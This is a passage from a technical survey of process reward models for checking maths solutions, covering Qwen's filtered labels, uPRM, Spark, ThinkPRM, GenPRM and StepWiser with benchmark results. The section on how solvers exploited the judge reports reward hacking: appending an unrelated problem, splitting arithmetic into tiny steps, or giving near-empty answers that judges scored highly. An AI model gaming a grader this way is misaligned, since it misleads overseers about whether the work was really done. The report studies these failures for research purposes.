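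Best-of-8 accuracy ranks the last three rows in the opposite order, although the differences are at most one point. Best-of-N measures only whether the final answer is right, which is also what rollout labels predict. As in ProcessBench, many solutions that reached the right answer to a hard problem contained a flawed step, including 43.4% of those that the Qwen team had people check for Omni-MATH. Rejecting such a solution is correct for a PRM but may lower its best-of-N accuracy.

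The meaning of the label also affects how to combine step scores. Suppose a PRM trained on rollouts scores four steps 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The first score already includes the risk of failing at any later step, so the product, 0.23, counts the same risk several times. The last score, 0.95, is a better estimate of success. In the Qwen experiments, the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or minimum worked best for those trained on judge or human labels.

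### Keeping the labels on which rollouts and judge agree

The Qwen team's remedy was a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and the judge's labels place the first error at the same step, or if neither set marks an error. The filter would drop the marble solution, because the rollout labels mark the cancelled 6s as correct and the judge marks them as wrong. It would also drop the letters solution if the weak completer had labelled its first step.

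The filter kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for rollout labels alone and 46.5 for judge labels alone. At this scale, filtering reduced the training data needed but did not improve on using only the judge's labels.

Filtering made much more difference on a larger set. When the Qwen team filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million, the ProcessBench score with hard labels rose from 40.2 to 66.5. The score with soft labels rose only to 49.3. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step trains the PRM to score it too low. Soft labels are also rough estimates, because eight completions give a standard error of about 0.18 when the true success rate is 0.5. The team did not isolate why filtering helped so much more on the larger set, but that set had over four times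 as many solutions left after filtering.

They also varied the success rate that a step had to exceed to count as correct. The most lenient rule, which required only one success out of eight, worked best. Raising the threshold to 7/8 cut the ProcessBench score from 40.2 to 29.5. Wrongly marking good steps as errors therefore seems to have done more harm than accepting some bad steps.

### A scorer that beats the judge behind its labels

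The Qwen team trained its released PRMs on filtered hard labels. On ProcessBench, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5 and the version with 72 billion scored 78.3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that helped label their data, scored 61.2 as a prompted critic. The smaller PRM, a discriminative model that writes nothing, therefore beat a model ten times its size that writes out its analysis. The reasoning model o1-mini, also a prompted critic, scored well above all three at 87.9.

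Copying the judge was not enough by itself to produce this result, since the PRM trained on the judge's unfiltered labels scored 46.5, well below the judge. The released PRM's training also used rollouts, and through them the correct answers, which the judge was not given. It also started from a model specialised in mathematics, but that alone does not explain the result, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored only 45.5 as a prompted critic.

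The gains were smaller in best-of-8 selection. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6%, compared with 66.2% for majority voting and 74.7% for an ideal selector. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, also reached 67.6% when it compared solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament. On a different group of test sets, with 64 solutions per problem, the 7-billion-parameter PRM averaged 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for majority voting. The larger PRM averaged 59.2%, below the 60.5% of Qwen's older ORM.

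### uPRM: a scorer trained without labels

The Qwen recipe still needs problems with known answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method, uPRM, uses the probabilities that a language model gives to a plus or minus sign after each step, without having the model write a critique.

The method first scores each possible position $j$ of the first error. It marks the steps before $j$ with a plus and step $j$ with a minus, and adds up the log-probabilities of those signs:

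$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

If there is no error, every step gets a plus and the first term disappears. Suppose the probabilities of a plus after the four steps of the notebook solution are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. A first error at step 3 then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, and no error has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.13. The model's best guess is therefore that the first error is at step 3.

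The baseline judge chooses the highest-scoring position for each solution separately. For training, Gadetsky and colleagues instead put about 13 solutions, each with its proposed signs, into one long text and average the scores. The earlier solutions and their signs serve as examples for the later ones, so a set of labels scores well if the labels are plausible together.

The PRM being trained is a separate discriminative scorer built on the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It proposes an error position for each solution in the batch, and reinforcement learning makes proposals with high joint scores more likely. An extra term in the objective keeps the PRM from becoming certain too early. The PRM could also score highly by calling every solution correct or every first step wrong, so the method adds a penalty when more than roughly three quarters of the batch falls into these two categories.

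Gadetsky and colleagues trained on the PRM800K solutions without the human labels. The table gives ProcessBench scores, with averages calculated from the four columns. The last row comes from *ScalePRM*, which reports scores for the same base model used as an ordinary prompted critic.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plus and minus signs only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
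| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Base model as prompted critic | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |

uPRM clearly beats the base model when both give bare judgements, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the improvement, but uPRM also went through training and the baseline did not, so the comparison does not separate the two. The ordinary prompted critic did better than uPRM on all four sets, although the gap is small outside GSM8K.

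Even so, the result supports the idea that judging ability can be distilled into a scorer. The base model already held information about which steps were wrong, and training let the scorer use it in a single pass over the solution, without new labels from people or a stronger model. The extra compute is needed during training, which took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same solutions.

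The supervised version was no better than uPRM at choosing among eight solutions. It averaged 60.0% on three test sets, and uPRM averaged 60.1%. Eight other PRMs, including the Qwen scorer that is far better at locating errors, averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. This is further evidence that best-of-8 accuracy is a poor measure of whether a verifier can find the wrong step.

### Spark: sixteen verifications for each solution

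In December 2025 Rahman and colleagues released Spark, another method that needs no known answers. They later retitled the paper *ScalePRM*. Spark gets its labels from a judge that writes out its reasons, and improves the labels by having the judge check each solution 16 times.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. Qwen3-32B then verified every solution 16 times, writing a rationale and a verdict for each step. The best version of the method takes a majority vote on each step separately. If 15 of the 16 verifications accept step 2 and only 5 accept step 3, the consensus is that step 2 is right and step 3 is wrong. The method then randomly picks one verification whose verdicts all match the consensus and uses it as a training example, so the trained verifier can learn from a complete written check.

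Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. A single verification agreed with them on 76% of the steps, and a vote of 16 agreed on 89%. If the verifications made independent mistakes at the same rate on every step, the vote would agree with them on about 98%. The gap between 89% and 98% suggests that the judge often makes the same mistake each time it verifies a step, which more votes cannot correct.

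They trained two main forms of verifier on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a discriminative one that writes only step verdicts and a generative one that adds rationales. The table shows their ProcessBench scores when trained on labels from different procedures.

| How the judge made the labels | Verdicts only | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| One verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One verification, then a critique and revision of it | 65.8 | 62.1 |
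| 16 verifications, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| 16 verifications, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verification with the correct answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

With step-by-step voting, the verdict-only model reached 67.5, compared with 66.4 for labels made with reference answers and 61.9 for GPT-4o as a prompted critic. Seeing the reference answer therefore gave the judge no advantage, though the gap is only 1.1 points and combining reference answers with voting might have done better. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge relies too much on the answer, accepting flawed steps when the result is right and rejecting sound ones when it is wrong. Rollout labels have a similar weakness.

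The experiment gives stronger evidence of distillation than uPRM does. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 as a prompted critic. When it judged the solutions itself, with step-by-step voting, the verifier trained on its labels scored 65.1. No larger model was involved, so the gain came from repeated judging and training.

The vote helped both forms of verifier, but in every row the one that writes rationales was worse at finding errors. Neither beat the 73.5 that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer had reached almost a year earlier. When Rahman and colleagues report outperforming open-source PRMs, they are comparing their models with Qwen's weaker PRM800K version, which scored 56.5.

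### Reinforcement learning with a step judge as the reward

A judge can also replace the answer key in training a solver. Rahman and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first fine-tuned it on 113,000 worked solutions to teach it a fixed format, then used reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems. The solver made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the judge's final verdict was "Yes" and the format was valid, and 0 otherwise. Training then used the reward relative to the group:

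$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If the judge accepts 4 attempts, those 4 get +1.73 each and the other 12 get −0.58 each. Training makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward for the solver | Average accuracy |
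|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 34.5% |
| Check against the correct answer | 43.9% |
| Judge with step verdicts only | 44.1% |
| Judge with rationales | 47.4% |

The judge that writes rationales gave the best reward, although it was slightly worse on ProcessBench. This may be because the reward uses only the final verdict, so finding the first error matters less than correctly accepting or rejecting the solution. The judge's reward also beat the one based on the answer key, perhaps because the judge can reject a right answer with bad reasoning, but the experiment does not test that explanation. The two AIME benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one more solved problem adds 3.3 points.

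Random rewards produced no improvement, which shows that not just any reward would have worked. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding answers that agreed with the majority of the solver's own attempts. At first this did as well as using the answer key, but it collapsed after 150 training steps, when the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

One way of giving credit for individual steps raised average accuracy on three benchmarks further, from 41.1% to 44.0%. It cancels the reward for steps the judge marked wrong in accepted solutions and the penalty for steps marked right in rejected ones.

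Gadetsky and colleagues used uPRM as a reward in PURE, a training framework from Cheng, Li and colleagues. PURE scores a solution by approximately its lowest step reward instead of the sum, so extra easy steps cannot make up for a bad one. In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Cheng and colleagues got average accuracies of 49.3% with step rewards alone, 48.3% with answer checks alone and 53.3% with both.

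With uPRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, against 43.2% when trained on answer checks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3%, against 52.6%. Training was much less stable with a supervised PRM that had the same architecture and training solutions, collapsing in fewer than 50 iterations for the 7B model and after several hundred for the 1.5B model. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Gadetsky and colleagues found that adding answer checks did not reliably help.

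A verifier may also become less useful for selecting solutions after a solver has trained on its rewards. Wang and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd was better than majority voting at choosing among Mistral-7B's solutions to 500 MATH problems before reinforcement learning (37.3% accuracy against 35.1%), but worse afterwards (41.1% against 42.3%). They suggest that the PRM was no longer strong enough to supervise the improved solver.

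### How solvers exploited the judge

The high scores in these experiments depended on restrictions that the researchers added after seeing solvers cheat. Rahman and colleagues found that, without format rules, the solver learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge apparently assessed the appended problem and gave full marks. Rewards from both step judges reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. The researchers then allowed exactly one answer and no text after it, which fixed the problem.

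Rewards for individual steps led to other tricks. One version gave 40% of the reward for the share of steps marked correct and 60% for the final verdict:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is the verdict. With an accepted answer and one wrong step, a 5-step solution earns 0.92 and a 39-step solution earns 0.99. The solver duly split simple arithmetic into tiny steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 later. Another reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, and the solver responded by putting its whole solution into a single step.

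Taking the lowest step reward, as PURE does, prevents padding, but a solver can still score well by writing one sensible opening step and stopping, because there are no later steps to lower the minimum. Gadetsky and colleagues saw this begin after about 100 iterations of training the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with uPRM. For a problem about a parabola through two points, the solver wrote only that it would start by using the points, and uPRM gave this 0.98.

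The supervised PRM failed sooner. By about iteration 30, the solver was producing empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM rated highly. To find out whether the labels or the training method caused the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by ordinary supervised learning on labels that uPRM had produced. The solver no longer produced empty responses, but it still exploited this PRM by writing a complete solution as one long step. The test used a single solver, but it suggests that the pattern of labels affects this weakness more than the training method does.

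## ThinkPRM and GenPRM: checking every step in writing before the verdict

In the Spark experiments, the verifier that wrote rationales was slightly worse at finding errors than the one that wrote only verdicts. Two other systems from 2025, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, gave the opposite result. Both write out a check of every step, but they are built on reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Spark was built on an ordinary chat model, which may explain part of the difference.

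Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built ThinkPRM by fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 written checks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained a verifier of the same name, which is separate from GenRM, to analyse each step in words and then write and run code that tests the step. Both teams claim that this kind of verifier needs far less training data than a discriminative PRM.

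### How untrained reasoning models fail as judges

A reasoning model can already solve hard problems, so the easiest approach is to ask it to check solutions without further training. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B-Preview and three R1-Distill models, which are Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on the 2,000 solutions in the two hardest parts of ProcessBench (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). They prompted each model to critique every step and then give a single "yes" or "no" for the whole solution.

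Many outputs had no readable verdict. On OlympiadBench, this was true of 13% of outputs from the 14-billion-parameter model and 51% from the smallest one. Sometimes the model put its verdict in the wrong format. It also sometimes started solving the problem instead of checking the solution, probably a habit from its training. In other cases it repeated itself or tried one method after another until it ran out of tokens.

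In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model checked a solution that evaluates the continued fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/…))). It found a real error in step 6, which was enough to reject the solution, but then tried to evaluate the fraction itself. Its algebra gave the correct value, √2, but a faulty numerical estimate gave 1 + √2, and the model went back and forth between the two without reaching a verdict.

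This model's accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000, close to the 8,192-token limit. A check that finished could also end in a verdict that did not follow from its reasoning. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that a symmetry argument lacked justification and that a claim of 45-degree angles seemed rushed, and then answered "yes, but with some reservations".

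The results also depended on the prompt. Changing a few words moved scores by up to 3 or 4 points, and changing what the prompt asked for had a much larger effect. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 40.1 when it had to give a verdict on every step, 50.6 when it gave a single yes or no, and 65.4 when it had to name the first wrong step before giving its verdict. The last prompt also produced the highest share of unreadable answers, at 18%.

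### How ThinkPRM learned from 1,000 chains

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on examples of good checking, which they call verification chains. Each chain critiques one step of a solution, marks it correct or incorrect, and goes on to the next. QwQ-32B-Preview received problems and solutions from PRM800K and wrote four chains for each solution.

The team kept a chain only if it had a readable verdict for every step, every verdict matched the human label, and the chain was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 chains, 486 for correct solutions and 514 for incorrect ones. The chains contain about 8,100 step verdicts in total and average 1,037 tokens each.

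This filter is much stricter than GenRM's, which checks only the final verdict. If a solution's ninth step is wrong, a model passes only by accepting the first eight steps and rejecting the ninth, which random guessing would do once in 512 tries on average. A model that accepts every step would still pass on every correct solution, which is one reason to balance correct and incorrect solutions.

Khalifa and colleagues trained one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 65,000 chains that passed the strict step filter, and another on 128,000 chains that passed a filter on the final verdict alone. The first copy guided search clearly better, despite training on about half as many chains.

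Training uses ordinary next-token prediction on the chains, as in GenRM. It took 1.5 hours on one GPU for the 14-billion-parameter model and 4.5 hours for QwQ-32B-Preview. To score a solution, ThinkPRM first writes its chain. The system then appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes the score as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

ThinkPRM therefore judges each step in words but gives a single score for all the steps together. If the solution is unfinished, the score covers the steps so far.

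### What fine-tuning repaired

The table compares each model before and after fine-tuning, with the share of unreadable outputs on OlympiadBench in brackets. The scores appear to measure whether the verifier correctly accepts or rejects the whole solution, since the untrained judges only had to answer yes or no. Judging the whole solution is easier than naming the first wrong step, so these scores are not comparable with the standard ProcessBench scores elsewhere in this report. Random guessing would score 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH.

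| Model | OlympiadBench, untrained | OlympiadBench, fine-tuned | Omni-MATH, untrained | Omni-MATH, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 | 75.7 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 | 74.0 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 | 73.2 |

Fine-tuning mostly stopped the three R1-Distill models from looping and giving unreadable verdicts, and after that their checks were usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The smallest model gained about 70 points. A thousand examples are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics, so it probably learned mainly to stay on the task, finish and answer in the right form.

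QwQ-32B-Preview improved too, but its share of unreadable outputs on OlympiadBench nearly doubled. Khalifa and colleagues had trained this model and the 14-billion-parameter one with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They expect full training to fix the problem but lacked the compute to try it.

Part of the improvement comes from the choice of prompt for the untrained models. With the prompt that asks for the first wrong step, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scores 77.7 and 76.6 on the two sets. Against that baseline, fine-tuning adds 9 or 10 points on each set, instead of 14.5 and 17.9. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the gain shrinks to 7.7 and 4.2 points.

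### 8,000 step labels against 712,000

Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with a scorer, a discriminative PRM they trained from the same backbone on all of PRM800K. The scorer was trained on 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions, while ThinkPRM's 1,000 chains correspond to about 8,000 labels, or roughly 1% as many. The table shows how the two performed.

| Test | Size | Solutions written by | ThinkPRM's result |
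|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, two hardest parts | 2,000 solutions | Various models | Up to 8 points higher |
| MATH-500, best-of-N | 100 problems | Qwen2.5-14B | Equal or higher at every N |
| MATH-500, beam search | 100 problems | Llama-3.2-3B | About 5 points higher |
| AIME 2024, best-of-N | 30 problems | Qwen2.5-32B | Equal or higher |
| GPQA-Diamond, physics part | 86 questions | Qwen2.5-32B | 8 points higher |
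| LiveCodeBench | 200 problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4.5 points higher |

In the beam search, the generator proposes four possible next steps for each partial solution, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps only the best. This test used the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM as the verifier. With a beam of 16 partial solutions, it also beat the best larger ready-made PRM in the comparison by more than 7 points.

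GPQA-Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, so these results suggest that written checking carries over to new subjects better than scoring does. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer also did poorly on LiveCodeBench. But the samples are small. A lead of 8 points on 86 questions is about seven questions, and 4.5 points on 200 problems is nine. The physics lead was also measured at 32 solutions per question, where the scorer's accuracy had dropped sharply. In a later comparison across 14 subjects, this recipe failed outside mathematics.

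The team may also have lowered the scorer's performance by using its score for the last step as its score for the whole solution. In the Qwen experiments, this method worked well for PRMs trained on rollouts but not for those trained on human labels, which can give a high score to a valid last step even after an early mistake.

ThinkPRM's advantage came mostly from the harder problems in MATH (levels 3 to 5 out of 5), since there is less for a long check to find in easy ones.

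ThinkPRM can also use more compute to reach a verdict, either by rechecking its own work or by averaging the scores of several independent chains. To make it recheck, the system appends a phrase such as "Let's verify again" and lets it continue, for up to four rounds in all. On 200 Omni-MATH cases, ThinkPRM used the extra tokens better than the untrained judge, whose score fell after about 16,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, ThinkPRM scored 7.2 points higher than the untrained judge and 15 points higher than the discriminative PRM. Averaging four chains added more than 5 points in the beam search, though in best-of-N selection eight chains were hardly better than four. With equal numbers of tokens, independent chains did about as well as rechecking or slightly better.

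Khalifa and colleagues report two weaknesses in the verifier. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they give little indication of how sure it is. It also writes its verdicts in order, so once it has marked a step as incorrect, it is more likely to reject later steps too.

### Relative progress as a step label

ThinkPRM used human labels to filter its chains. Zhao and colleagues replaced them with rollouts and a model judge. They took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write solutions, and estimated the success rate after each step with rollouts from a second Qwen model. Their labels depend on how much each step changes this rate. If $V_t$ is the estimated success rate after step $t$, and $V_0$ the rate from the problem alone, then

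$$P_t = \frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}, \qquad \text{label}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P_t \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the notebook problem, the bad subtraction in step 3 had a hard label of 1. Its relative progress is 0.125 / 0.875 = 0.14, so the new rule marks it as wrong.

The rule also helps with correct steps in hard problems. If the completer solves the five-letters problem 5% of the time, and still 5% of the time after a correct first step, the ratio is 1 and the step counts as correct. With only eight completions, there is about a two-in-three chance that all of them fail, which would make the hard label 0. Zhao and colleagues therefore used 128 completions per step when the success rate on the problem was below 10%, 64 for most other problems and 32 for the easiest.

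Relative progress still accepts some invalid steps, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, because they do not lower the chance of a right answer. It can also reject a correct step that starts an awkward method. Such a step might cut the success rate from 0.9 to 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.67. Sampling noise can also cause a correct step to be rejected. If the true success rate stays at 0.5 and each estimate uses 64 completions, the measured ratio falls below the 0.8 threshold about one time in ten.

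A GenPRM trained on these labels scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one judgement per step, while a GenPRM trained on hard labels scored 73.2. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 lowered the score to 72.3, probably because random error then causes many neutral steps to be rejected. The team also used ProcessBench to compare the thresholds, so the 2-point gain may be slightly overstated.

### Checking a step in words and then in code

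GenPRM was trained on text generated by QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model that generated ThinkPRM's training text. For each step, QwQ-32B wrote an analysis and then a Python script to check whatever code could check. The system ran the script and returned the output to the model. If the output contradicted the analysis, the model usually rechecked the step until the two agreed. Finally, it identified the first wrong step or stated that there was none.

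Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts matched the relative-progress labels at every step. The Qwen team's consensus filter works the same way but uses a different kind of rollout label. Zhao and colleagues' filter removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

One GenPRM example shows how code can correct the written analysis. The problem is to simplify cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°, and the solution begins by replacing cos 86° with sin 2°. GenPRM's written analysis accepted this step because it wrongly treated 86 as 90 − 2. Its script then compared the two values and showed that they were unequal. GenPRM's next output suggested a rounding problem, but the values, about 0.070 and 0.035, were too far apart for that. After several more turns, GenPRM derived that cos 86°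 equals sin 4° and rejected the step.

GenPRM's score for a step is the probability it assigns to "Yes" after this text. With more compute, it can sample several separate checks and average their probabilities, as GenRM does with its rationales. A step counts as correct if the average is above 0.5.

### GenPRM against larger scorers

The table shows standard ProcessBench scores. The verdict-only version learned from the same 23,000 examples without the analysis and the code.

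| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only version, 7B | 63.9 | 65.8 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen scorer, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM 7B, one check | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen scorer, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM 7B, eight checks | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM 32B, eight checks | 85.1 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 82.6 |

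With eight checks, but not with one, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beats a scorer ten times its size. With one check, it leads the Qwen scorer of the same size by only 1.7 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter GenPRM also needs eight checks to beat GPT-4o, scoring 63.4 against 61.9. With one check, it scores 57.3.

GenPRM's advantage is on the harder problems. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer stayed ahead even when GenPRM made eight checks. On OlympiadBench, GenPRM with one check located 68.3% of the errors, compared with 55.7% for the Qwen scorer, but it passed fewer of the error-free solutions (76.6%, compared with 85.5%). When eight checks were averaged, GenPRM located 74.0% of the errors and passed 83.5% of the error-free solutions.

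These checks take a lot of compute. GenPRM writes about 2,800 tokens to check one MATH solution and 4,100 to check one AIME solution. Checking a MATH solution eight times takes about 22,000 tokens, whereas the Qwen scorer writes none.

GenPRM also beat the other PRMs in best-of-N selection on four mathematics benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues then compared it with majority voting by the number of tokens used on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Majority voting did better when few tokens were available, because sampling more solutions helped more than checking existing ones, but GenPRM did better with many tokens.

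### How much running the code helps

Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM on different parts of the text, and also left parts out at test time. Every version that writes anything averaged eight checks.

| Training text | Text used at test time | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | None | 60.0 |
| Code | Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code | Code, run | 69.6 |
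| Analysis | Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, not run | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, run | 80.5 |

Running the code adds 5.4 points when the verifier writes nothing else, but only 0.6 when it also writes an analysis. Most of the improvement comes from the written analysis. A script can check whether cos 86° equals sin 2°, but the model chooses what to compute, so if it misreads the problem, the script will probably contain the same misreading. Reasoning models are also good at routine algebra without code, so running code catches fewer additional errors.

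The 18.8-point gap between the verdict-only and analysis versions overstates the effect of writing out the analysis, because only the analysis version averages eight checks. For the full GenPRM, that averaging accounts for 5.3 points.

### Critiques that guide a revision

A generator can also use a written check to revise its solution. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the generator GenPRM's analysis of the steps that GenPRM had rejected and asked for a new solution, up to three times. They tested Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as generators on four benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, which was 45.7% before any revision.

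| Critic | After one revision | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| R1-Distill 7B, untrained as a critic | 46.8% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| GenPRM 7B | 49.8% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

GenPRM started from the same R1-Distill model in the second row, so most of the difference between them comes from GenPRM's training as a verifier, although the two also used different prompts. Most of the gain came from the first revision. Self-criticism had little effect and could lower scores, as when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 42.4% to 41.4% after three rounds.

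The gains from using GenPRM as a critic were uneven. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 51.6% to 62.7% on AMC23, but only from 34.5% to 34.9% on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and maths questions. The generator may have been unable to make the corrections that the Minerva Math critiques called for.

### How much supervision stands behind the few labels

The claim that ThinkPRM needs only 1% of the labels is correct as a count, but ThinkPRM also learned from the text of the critiques. The discriminative PRM learned one symbol per step, which gave it 712,000 training targets. ThinkPRM's thousand chains of 1,037 tokens contain about 1.04 million. The count of 8,000 labels for ThinkPRM also leaves out those that Khalifa and colleagues used to reject unsuitable chains.

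GenPRM relied even more on its teacher. Zhao and colleagues report that QwQ-32B scores 83.7 on ProcessBench when prompted as a critic, higher than any version of GenPRM, including the 32-billion-parameter one with eight checks. GenPRM is therefore a useful way to transfer most of a strong judge's ability to a smaller model, but it does not show that 23,000 examples would be enough without such a judge.

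The labels also took a lot of compute. If a typical solution has eight steps and each step gets 64 completions, labelling one solution takes 512 completions. The consensus filter started from roughly 47,000 solutions, so the total would be around 24 million completions, and a program had to check each one against a known answer.

ThinkPRM's results show that a stronger teacher is not always necessary. After training on chains it had written itself, QwQ-32B-Preview scored at least 4 points higher than it had with its best prompt before training. The new information in this training came from human labels, which were used to separate the model's good checks from its bad ones. The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM also finished far ahead of its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, although the 14-billion-parameter model was already the better judge before training.

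The same caution applies to the comparison with scorers. When both are trained on 23,000 examples, the verdict-only version of GenPRM scores 15 points lower than the full version with one check each. But the Qwen scorer of the same size, trained on many more solutions, reaches 73.5, which is within 2 points of the full GenPRM with one check. A scorer can therefore get close to this level, but it needs more labelled data.

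Neither team tested a model that was trained on the teacher's critiques but gave its verdicts without first writing a critique. That test would distinguish what a verifier learns by training on good critiques from what it gains by writing its own.

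## StepWiser: separating the effect of written reasoning from the effect of reinforcement learning

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learned offline, from critiques that a model had written before training began. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a step judge on its own attempts at checking. They also trained versions that gave only a verdict or learned offline. Comparing these versions gives an estimate of how much of the improvement comes from writing an analysis and how much from reinforcement learning. The solver and the judge were both Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

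### Dividing a solution into chunks

Many PRMs split solutions into steps at blank lines, but this often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces. In one solution, an entire step was "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which gives a judge nothing to check.

Xiong and colleagues therefore taught the solver to divide its own reasoning into larger chunks. Each chunk has a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing one calculation, and a new chunk begins when the purpose changes. To make training examples, they had the solver write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems, kept up to four correct ones per problem, and had Llama-3.1-70B mark the chunks. After fine-tuning on these examples, the larger solver wrote 6.8 steps per solution instead of 9.9, with the same accuracy on MATH-500.

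With the smaller model, chunks raised the ProcessBench scores of judges trained by reinforcement learning by 4 to 5 points but made almost no difference to the scores of supervised judges.

### Labels from the change in success rate

For the labels, the team took 40,000 problems that the solver sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and completed each solution 16 times from the end of every chunk. If $V_t$ is the share of completions from chunk $t$ that reach the correct answer, a chunk counts as correct under each of three rules when

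$$\text{absolute: } V_t > 0 \qquad \text{ratio: } \frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}} > \gamma \qquad \text{effective reward: } V_t + \alpha\,(W_t - W_{t-1}) > 0$$

Here $W_t = 1 - (1 - V_t)^4$ is the chance that at least one of four completions succeeds. The absolute rule gives the usual hard label, and the ratio rule is essentially the one GenPRM uses. The effective reward adapts a 2024 proposal by Setlur and colleagues. For the larger model, $\gamma$ was 0.7 and $\alpha$ was 0.8.

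Like the ratio rule, the effective-reward rule rejects the bad subtraction in the notebook problem. The success rate falls from 0.875 to 0.125, so the effective reward is 0.125 − 0.8 × 0.586 = −0.34.

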